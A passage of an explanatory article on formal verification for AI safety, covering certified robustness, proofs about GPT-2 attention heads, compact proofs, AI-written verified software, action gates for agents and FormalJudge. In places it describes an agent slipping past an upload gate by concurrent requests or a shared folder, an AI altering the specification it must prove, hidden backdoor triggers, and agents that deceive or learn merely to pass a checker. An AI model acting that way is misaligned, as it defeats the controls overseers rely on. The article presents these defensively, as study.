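Training the same architecture for a larger radius, 8/255, lowers its standard accuracy by 26 points, to 57.2%, and its certified accuracy is only 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on very few of these images, so nearly all the missing certificates are due to real weaknesses in the network, and a better verifier would hardly raise the certified accuracy.

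A better verifier could greatly narrow the uncertainty about the wide network at 2/255. That network is both correct and robust on between 60.3% and 74.6% of images, and the normal network on between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, nobody can yet say which network is more robust, even though the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. Across the six networks, the attempts that ran out of time took almost 35 days of computing.

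Each certificate is a proof about one image. Certified accuracy is a statistic from a sample of 10,000 images, and it predicts how often new photographs of the same kind could be certified. Getting the guarantee for a particular new photograph requires running the verifier on it. Even then, the result shows only that the network's answer is stable, since nobody has yet labeled the photograph with the correct answer.

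### Stating and searching "all prompts"

The natural claim to prove about a language model would be that its output has some desirable property for every prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every one of them in the worst case. A verifier that uses the model's internals can do better, but only if the set of prompts has a structure it can exploit.

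Images whose pixel values differ slightly look alike, so allowing each pixel value to vary within a small range gives a meaningful set of inputs. Text lacks this structure, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For text, researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, and allow small changes to those numbers.

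That makes the mathematics easier, but the set may contain no text other than the original. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes of about 0.001 to 0.002 per number, which by their calibration is 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. Such a certificate covers infinitely many inputs but only one prompt that somebody could type.

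The property to be proved is also hard to state. "Harmless" has no formal definition, and because a model writes its answer one token at a time, a claim about a whole answer involves many runs of the network. Existing proofs therefore cover simpler properties, such as which of two tokens the model prefers.

The architecture also makes verification harder. For each token, a part of the network called an attention head scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Because each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the prompt, fixing which ReLUs are on and off no longer reduces the network to a linear formula. Limiting the Lipschitz constant could make verification easier, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that it stops a head from concentrating sharply on one token, which language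 models need to do.

### What the proofs about language models cover

Zhang and colleagues studied the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. They took a particular prompt, let every number in its embeddings change by up to ε, and asked whether a head would keep giving the most weight to the same token.

The method bounds the attention weights and then uses the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose the bounds allow a head to give three tokens weights of 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token must have the largest weight.

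For a perturbation radius of ε = 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified the top token in 70.2% of cases in the first layer. Their attacks failed to change it in 72.7%, so only 2.5% of cases remained undecided. In the second layer, they certified 47.9% of cases, while attacks failed in 78.1%. The gap was wider in a larger version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. At half the radius, they certified 41.1% of cases in that model's second layer, while attacks failed in 90.9%. Certification took about 45 minutes per sample.

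Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. Beyond that layer, the method estimates the error by sampling and enlarges the estimate by a safety factor, but a sample can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but does not make the method sound. The same limitation applies to their result for the complete model, which certified that the next token would stay the same for 20 of 50 prompts.

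The certificates can still reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. Earlier research had given two first-layer heads the same role, attending to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, using ε = 0.0005, and certified one head's choice on all 60 prompts but the other's on only one.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, set out to verify a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one task. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model was the size of GPT-2, with its normalisation layers removed and with attention and activation functions that a solver can handle more easily.

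A search of this model found a circuit with 17 connections that chose the wrong quotation mark for one of 512 fresh prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, a circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had hardly isolated anything. Somani therefore built a verifiable circuit by replacing attention heads with short programs and retraining only the weights attached to them.

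The verified circuit has three connections, which lead from the embeddings through one feed-forward layer and one program to the output. The proof shows that the correct mark scores higher than the other one on 1,280 listed prompts with the rest of the network switched off. A third token could still score higher than both. A solver also found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

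As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its choices against the right answers. The solver adds a guarantee about infinitely many internal states. By the same reasoning as for the Lipschitz constant, the choice stays the same as long as each number in the circuit's final internal state changes by less than m/s, where m is the right mark's lead and s is a sum that depends only on the output weights. The smallest value of m/s among the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

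The full model hardly needs this circuit. When Somani switched off both heads that had been replaced by programs, the model still produced the right mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts through other routes that existed before the replacement. A proof about the circuit is therefore not a proof about the model unless someone also accounts for these other routes, which may behave differently on other prompts.

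Agarwal and colleagues took a more general approach and translated a simple transformer into a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton reads a string one token at a time, moving between a finite number of states and multiplying numbers along the way. Computer scientists already have methods for comparing these automata and checking their properties.

The translation starts from the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which a program can update token by token if it stores the current average and the total weight. (The printed construction divides by the total weight one time too many, but omitting the last division fixes this.) The translation then tabulates the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length, and compresses the table into an automaton. The result is exact if the table's structure is simple enough, and otherwise its error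 is bounded.

The theorem covers transformers with a single attention layer, and strings up to the chosen length. The computation required grows exponentially with that length. For beginnings and endings of at most two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to any real transformer, and they do not think their construction is the only reason for the exponential growth.

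### Compact proofs

A proof can more realistically cover every input if it can use an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" covers 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The goal was to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Running a model on every list gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Each number added to the list length also multiplies the number of possible lists by 64.

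The models use a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and copies whatever it attends to into the output. For example, in the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the number 50 gets a weight of 3.4 against 3 for the three 49s combined, or just over half the total. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A compact proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a model's weights with a theorem that this bound never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof, and a shorter run makes the proof more compact.

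Gross and colleagues used their explanation to shorten the run. One of their programs checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the least favourable order and uses the results to cover all the other lists. Another program uses more of the explanation and checks even less.

| What the program does | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
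| Runs the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Uses the explanation more fully | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the computation by only a further factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models' actual accuracy doesn't change; the guarantee is weaker because the proof uses less information about them.

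In the calculation that sets the attention weights, the pattern that Gross and colleagues describe is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. The rest looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but their explanation doesn't cover how it behaves, so a proof has to assume that it takes the worst possible values.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in size. In the worst case, they all count against the right answer and total 10, which is enough to overturn it. Without knowing how the terms are related, nobody can prove that this never happens.

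The way a proof handles the unexplained terms can drastically change the bound. One method proved an accuracy of at least 63%, while a blunter one that took about as much computation proved only 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful. These models had a single layer. In a deep network, the worst case from each layer feeds into the next, and Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

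### How faithful the explanations are

Explanations of larger models leave more out. Researchers usually obtain them by training a second network to imitate part of the model using features that people can label, such as "workplace culture". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such networks for models from five families by rewording the input. In their leading example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for disease-causing cultures. When the sentence is slightly reworded, it activates features for workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

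Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after each rewording. In one stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over the layers. About five remained after another model rephrased the whole sentence. A different kind of stand-in for the same model kept about 18 after the synonym change and 14 after the rephrasing, so the results depend heavily on how researchers build the stand-in.

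Rewording can also change the model's output, and a faithful explanation should then change too. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly, using a verifier to bound the largest difference between the stand-in's output and the original's over a whole region of internal states. The bounds showed that the stand-ins become less faithful in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was not just a weakness of the verifier.

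Training the stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the certified difference by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. But for a typical input, the verifier could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place. The regions also come from internal states observed layer by layer, rather than from following a set of prompts through the whole network, so the guarantees do not combine into one about GPT-2 as a whole. Any compact proof based on such a stand-in would have to carry the remaining difference through every later layer as noise.

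### Estimates in place of proofs

Another response to the noise is to seek something weaker than a proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed studying heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent unless somebody has found a connection between them. Such an estimate follows from the structure of the network, as a compact proof does, but it can turn out to be wrong when somebody finds a connection that it left out.

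In the example with 100 unexplained terms, a proof can show only that those terms might overturn the answer. If each term is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that they cancel the lead of 5 is about three in ten million. Confirming a failure rate that low by testing would take about ten million trials without a failure, so this kind of estimate could account for rare failures that tests are unlikely to find.

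In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, tested related methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small transformers. Estimates based on the models' internal states were better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias, was better still.

The presumption of independence is least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. If a hidden trigger pushes all 100 terms in the same direction, the true probability of failure is the probability that the trigger appears, and an attacker can make it appear at will. An estimate that doesn't account for the trigger will still be three in ten million.

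## Proving AI-written software and limits on agents' actions

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model itself, but computer scientists have been proving things about ordinary software for decades. The programs a model writes are ordinary software, and so is the code that controls whether an AI agent may delete a file or send a payment. Proofs about this software don't depend on how the model works or on its goals, so they remain valid when a developer replaces the model with a newer one.

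### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

The AI can write both the program and the proof, because nobody needs to trust the author of a proof that a proof checker has accepted. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that if the model hallucinates an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

An example adapted from *CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the work divides. Suppose somebody wants a function that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The specification is that for every n from 0 to 65,536, the function returns n(n − 1)/2. The upper limit is there because a larger n would overflow a 32-bit integer, as in the binary search bug. An AI writes this code:

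```
sum = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    sum = sum + i
    i = i + 1
return sum
```

To prove something about a loop without running it for every n, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every round. The AI proposes one:

> sum = i(i − 1)/2, and i ≤ n

The verifier then checks three things:

1. At the start, sum and i are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards. The round changes sum to i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals i(i + 1)/2, and that is the formula for i + 1. The loop runs only when i is below n, so i + 1 is at most n.
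3. When the loop stops, i is no longer below n. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, and sum is n(n − 1)/2.

The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one in every round.

If the AI had proposed sum = i(i + 1)/2 instead, the verifier would have rejected it, because the formula is true at the start but one too high after the first round. The verifier would also have rejected "sum is never negative", which is true in every round but too weak to prove the final result.

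Programmers used to have to write invariants themselves. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes this as a barrier to wider use, since most developers have never studied the logic involved. The developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, therefore built a tool that uses a language model to supply the missing annotations.

Even if an AI cannot get an invalid proof past the checker, it might change the statement it has to prove. Replacing "every n from 0 to 65,536" with "n = 0", for example, would make the proof trivial. The AI must therefore be unable to change the specification. Axiom, a company that used AI agents to verify cryptographic circuits, runs a separate program to check that the agents have proved the theorem Axiom gave them. Anthropic took the same precaution when its agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under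 two weeks. A comparison program confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as Lean's mathematical library states it, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Verifying it took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material, or 23 for every line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed more than five lines of proof for every line of code.

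Changes also took a lot of work to verify. When the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, re-verifying the kernel took around a person-year. Donaldson quotes critics who predicted this problem in 1979. They wrote that a fanatical researcher might spend years verifying a program that would never change, but that real programs change all the time.

For some buyers the result was worth the price. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had attackers test verified components in its HACMS programme. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an optionally piloted Little Bird helicopter around the seL4 kernel. The attackers started with control of the compartment that ran the camera software but could not reach the critical functions from there. Much of the helicopter's other software was unverified, and the kernel protected the aircraft by containing it. People hope to contain AI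 agents in a similar way.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

AI has made proofs much faster to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports a 7,800-line compiler proof that took about 96 hours with AI and would have taken months by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

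The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test calls the library through an entry point that accepts any string of bytes. Such a test already contains most of a specification, but a proof has to show that the program doesn't crash on any input, not just the ones the fuzzer tries.

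Claude proved this for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In the usual form of a certificate, the system S is the compiled test program. The property P is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into the code). X contains every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A includes mathematical models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple design.

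Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. At seL4's rate of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because a machine may write a far longer proof than a person would, and the seL4 team proved much more about its kernel than that it doesn't crash. But nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because a proof checker verifies them.

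The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that, during this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. Attackers often exploit this kind of error to take over a computer. Other bugs were logic errors. Proof attempts are good at exposing these because they get stuck at exactly the case the code doesn't handle.

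The guarantee has limits that matter to anyone who uses these libraries:

- It covers the entry points that the fuzz tests call. An application that uses other functions, or calls them in another order, may fall outside it.
- Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired version.
- The proofs leave out multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and faulty hardware.
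- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most personal computers and phones use other processors.

When a proof covers the compiled code, a compiler bug can't invalidate it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason to verify compiled code on x86 too, the processor family in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Zellic and V12 combined frontier models with expert guidance to produce what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering the entire run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. They have so far announced a proof for only one program, which suggests that moving from RISC-V to common hardware still takes considerable work.

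A library that never crashes may still do the wrong thing. For example, a parser that ignored its input and returned nothing would pass every no-crash proof. In two cases, Claude went beyond no-crash proofs. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard implementation.

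That second proof needed a mathematical statement of what CPython does, and that statement could be wrong. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, about 850 at that rate, were known edge cases. Even with an existing program to copy, the researchers needed tests to find out how well their mathematical statement matched it.

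### How far AI has removed the obstacles

Donaldson, of Imperial College London, is a useful source because he has experience with both proof and testing. He worked mainly on formal methods for about 12 years, then shifted most of his effort to fuzzing, which "just works" on large systems. He now thinks formal methods "might finally have their day", and dates the change to the frontier models of late 2025. ARIA funds his new project as part of its work on cybersecurity, so he has an interest in being right, but he also says where he expects AI to help less.

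He is most optimistic about using AI to write proofs, which are hard to find but easy to check. AI can also repair proofs after the code changes. If it does so reliably, the objection from 1979 is much weaker. He is less hopeful about fully automatic verifiers, which have to search through a program's possible states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, and even a capable language model can't reduce it.

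With these tools, renaming a variable can make a solver fail on a proof it handled before, even though the program's behavior hasn't changed. Donaldson reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services had this problem with their verified authorization engine, the software that decides who may do what in a customer's cloud account, and that it became bad enough to delay releases. An AI agent could keep rephrasing the annotations until the proof succeeds again.

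Published benchmarks suggest that success still depends heavily on the program. In *CONVER*, a language model proposes a contract for each function in a C program, stating what the function requires and what it guarantees. A conventional verifier then checks whether each function meets its contract and whether the guarantees together establish the property the user wants for the whole program. If a function breaks its contract, the model has to weaken the guarantee, and if the guarantees don't establish the property, it has to strengthen them. The tool stops after at most ten rounds, even if the checks still fail.

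| Programs | Number | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple C programs | 45 | 82–96% |
| Simple models of embedded systems, translated into C | 17 | 82–88% |
| Harder models of the same kind | 24 | 67% |
| Programs with recursion and many loops | 11 | 55–64% |
| Parsers for X.509 security certificates | 6 | 33–50% |

The ranges in the first row reflect results from three language models. The X.509 figures amount to two or three programs out of six, so they are weak evidence about parsers in general. They also date from May 2026, and agents with more time and computing power can do better, as Anthropic's project shows. But its 123 verified libraries are only the successes, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts.

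It is easy to overstate what an AI has verified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked a model to formalise a set of the company's tools for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but point out that this doesn't show the code is correct. The AI wrote a mathematical description of the code and proved things about the description, so the proofs may not hold for the code itself if the two differ. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this particular gap because they start from the compiled program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from a claim that a system has been "formally verified", because people mean such different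 things by it.

Donaldson also suspects that people who can ask an AI whenever they get stuck will learn less. He expects fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. That could become a problem if proofs become easier to produce while specifications still need expert review.

### Rules that an agent cannot break

An AI agent also does things that nobody can verify in advance, such as choosing which files to open or which messages to send. Its developer can still put a gate between the agent and the outside world. The agent proposes an action, the gate checks it against fixed rules, and only permitted actions go ahead.

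A limit on uploads shows how to prove something about such a gate. Suppose an agent may send at most 10 MB to outside networks. The gate records the amount c already sent, starting from zero. When the agent asks to send another s megabytes, the gate agrees only if

> c + s ≤ 10

and then adds s to c. The statement c ≤ 10 is an invariant, just like the one for the loop. It is true at the start, and no permitted upload can make it false. The proof doesn't mention the agent at all, so it holds for a helpful agent, a confused one and one that is trying to steal data.

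The proof assumes that the gate handles one request at a time. Suppose 6 MB have gone out and the agent makes two requests for 4 MB each at once. If the gate checks both before updating c, it approves both, and the total reaches 14 MB. The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to send data. An agent that can write to a shared folder, which another program copies to the internet, can get around the limit without breaking the gate's rule.

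A solver can check access rules before the agent starts. A company might want to know whether any request would let its agent read the payroll database. The agent might belong to a group that belongs to another group, which somebody once gave access to everything, and an engineer can easily overlook such a chain. The solver searches for a request that the rules would allow but the company wants to forbid. If it finds one, the company has a specific mistake to correct. If it proves that none exists, the proof holds for every request those rules cover.

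These checks are dependable partly because they use facts that a computer can read directly, such as a file size, an account name or a network address. A rule like "the agent must not mislead the customer" can't be checked this way. A gate can also only block actions, so one that stops an agent from sending the wrong file can't make it send the right one.

### FormalJudge: from text to facts to a verdict

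*FormalJudge* tries to extend formal checking to instructions written in ordinary language. Its leading example is an agent that has to book a trip to Paris under two conditions: the budget is $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March, and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge examines the record in four steps:

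1. A language model breaks the instruction into small questions, such as what the trip cost and when the flight arrives.
2. The system answers them from the record. Ordinary code reads the answers that are already in labelled fields, and a language model supplies the rest.
3. The system writes the facts and rules in Dafny. Here the cost is 750, the budget 800, the arrival date 16 March and the check-in date 15 March.
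4. A solver decides whether the facts satisfy every rule. The budget rule holds because 750 is at most 800. The date rule fails because the hotel stay starts before the flight arrives, so the verdict is "unsafe".

Every step except the last depends on the language model's judgement. In step 1 the model selects which facts matter, and in step 2 it turns text into those facts. The example contains a translation error. The user asked for a stay that starts *on* the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that check-in is *no earlier* than arrival. The solver would correctly report that a hotel booking from 18 March satisfies this rule, even though it would leave the traveller without a bed for two nights.

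FormalJudge nevertheless did better than other ways of using the same language model as a judge. These are the average accuracies across seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model behind every method:

| What the judge looks for | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Breaches of a user's conditions | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
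| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three AI models. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, which all the methods used, so its inclusion doesn't obviously favour FormalJudge over the others. But when the voters make the same mistake, a verdict that repeats it counts as correct. Even by this measure, FormalJudge got almost a quarter of the cases about unsafe tool use wrong.

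The paper attributes the advantage over Python to mathematical proof, which covers all inputs, whereas a script covers only particular ones. That explanation doesn't fit the Paris example, because every fact is a fixed value by the time the solver runs, and a line of Python can compare 750 with 800 just as reliably. The gain may come mostly from asking the model small, separate questions instead of one big one. An experiment that kept the first two steps and replaced only the solver would help settle this.

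In the paper, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time, while ordinary AI judges got worse as the agents grew. Small questions would also explain this result. A larger agent can tell a more convincing story, but that matters less to a judge that only has to check whether a file exists. Elaborate deceptions were easier to catch than simple omissions because they left more traces in the record.

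Agents could also use the verdicts to correct themselves. After three rounds of feedback that named the broken rules, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its safety score from 70.7% to 99.8%, compared with 85.5% after feedback from the best ordinary judge. Precise feedback is easier to act on. But an agent that revises its work until it passes a checker may learn only to pass the checker, so how much a score near 100% shows about safety depends on the checker's rules.

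According to the paper, the remaining errors come mainly from the language model, which either breaks the instruction into the wrong questions or misreads the record. FormalJudge is therefore best understood as automated oversight with a reliable last step. It also checks a record of past events, so preventing a bad booking would require running it on the agent's plan before anyone pays.

### Which tasks have a checkable result

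How much a proof can contribute varies from task to task, and most tasks have some part that a computer can check:

| Task | What a proof can establish | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | The result is in order and contains the same items | Almost nothing |
| Reading a file format | No input crashes the program, and it follows the published standard | Whether the standard is a good one |
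| Controlling access | No request outside the rules succeeds | Whether the rules give the right people access |
| Running a language model on a server | The server computes exactly what the model's weights define | Whether the model's answers are any good |
| Medical advice | The dose is within a listed range | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Persuasion | The figures quoted match their source | Whether the argument misleads or manipulates |
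| Research | The calculation or theorem is correct | Whether the question was worth asking and the evidence supports the conclusion |

The row about servers describes Donaldson's new project, Keystone. He likes servers as a target for proof because a language model has an unusually clean definition, with its next token being a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Proving that a fast, heavily optimised server computes that function would rule out whole classes of faults, such as mixing up two customers' conversations. The server would still deliver a harmful answer unchanged if the model produced one.

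Only a small part of each task in the lower rows can be proved. For example, a proof could show that a letter quotes every figure correctly, but the letter could still be fraudulent. People also increasingly use general-purpose AI for these tasks, and proof search cannot define good advice, however much it improves.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on generated inputs. He broadly favours having AI write verified software but objects to treating this as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He argues that conventional software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using general models for those tasks. A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, since a few lines of code can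 repeatedly query it for the best next action and send the answer to a robot.

In Anthropic's library project, a general-purpose model wrote proofs about conventional code, but those proofs place no limits on what the model does in its next conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will eventually rewrite learned skills as ordinary, verifiable code. This is already realistic for parsers and interpreters, but a program that gives medical advice would lack a specification to verify it against, just as the network it replaced did.

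The second point is a weaker objection to a gate on actions, because the gate restricts a model inside a loop as it would any other agent. If the robot's controls accept only permitted commands, it doesn't matter who wrote the loop. But whoever runs the loop has to install the gate, and people who want to misuse a model won't install it.

Verified software still helps in that case, because it protects the intended victim. An attacker's AI can't exploit memory errors in a file parser that has none, however capable the AI is and whoever controls it. But verified software doesn't stop the same AI from talking an employee into giving away a password.

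## Specifications: what was written and what was meant

An AI can write a program and its proof, but somebody still has to say what the program should do. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement requires and what people meant by it. Because of this gap, a program can provably meet its specification and still do something nobody wanted.

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Each further requirement rules out more wrong answers. For the input 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3:

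| Requirement added | Wrong output still allowed |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | 7, 8 |
| Every item in the output comes from the input | An empty list |
| Every item in the input appears in the output | 1, 3 |
| Each item appears as often as in the input | None |

For whole numbers, the full specification allows exactly one output, but it still has omissions, each easy to fix once someone has thought of it. It sets no time limit, so the routine could try every possible order, which for 20 different items might take 77 years at a billion orders a second. It doesn't forbid the routine from sending a copy of the list to a stranger. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, it doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first.

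### Memory safety: an exact definition

For some properties the gap is very small. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released. Whenever it uses an address a, there must be a reserved block, starting at address b and n bytes long, such that

> b ≤ a < b + n

These are all facts about the machine, so the definition is the same for a file parser and a video game, and it doesn't depend on what the programmer intended. This is one reason Anthropic's project could cover 123 libraries without a formal description of what each one is for.

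### Rewording: proof through a stand-in

It is hard to specify that a chatbot must recognise a question however it is worded. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, but people can ask in countless ways, and nobody has a formal definition of "every sentence with this meaning". Researchers therefore use a stand-in, a region of numbers that is supposed to represent those sentences.

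The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition, takes this approach. One classifier handles questions about whether the chatbot is human, and the other handles medical queries. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designers built each problem:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise and generated rewordings of it, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
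2. They used another model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each version into a point with 30 coordinates.
3. They drew the smallest box around those points, running from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate.
4. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

In two dimensions, if three rewordings lie at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1), the smallest box containing them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the other. A new rewording at (0.45, 0.3) falls outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof does cover the corner at (0.4, 0.5), though there may be no sentence there, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners.

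*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the benchmark, calls this mismatch the embedding gap. It reports that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. The region may also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. In the study, a language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence is in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

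All 1,080 problems also require the positive label, so a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would satisfy them all. Testing it on a few ordinary sentences would reveal the flaw.

Researchers can measure how good a stand-in is by generating new rewordings and counting how many fall inside verified boxes. Casadio and colleagues found a trade-off: small regions are easier to verify but capture fewer new sentences. Boxes fitted to rewordings were easier to verify and captured more new sentences than cubes drawn around single sentences. But the count is an empirical estimate from a sample of rewordings, and an attacker will look for a wording that the boxes miss. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a measure used as a stand-in for harm can track it well in normal situations but may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for the measure.

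### Harm: no agreed definition

Many proposed safety rules forbid an AI from causing harm. By one obvious definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses cases in which this definition gives the wrong answer.

In one case, a military drone has to choose between two neighbouring camps and bombs the refugees instead of the rebels who were about to kill them. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this definition the bombing did them no harm. In another case, a man considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so by the same definition the man's decision harmed him.

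Beckers and colleagues propose a definition with two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default, which represents what the person could normally expect.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A causal definition of harm can hold some facts as they actually were when determining what caused an outcome. If a drone bombs refugees whom rebels would otherwise have killed, the rebels do not kill them because the drone already has. With that fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them. Harm also depends on the default. A man who keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to someone does no harm if the default is that the other person receives nothing. But if he is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season, the default changes, and keeping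 the clubs harms the caddy. For the same reason, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe.

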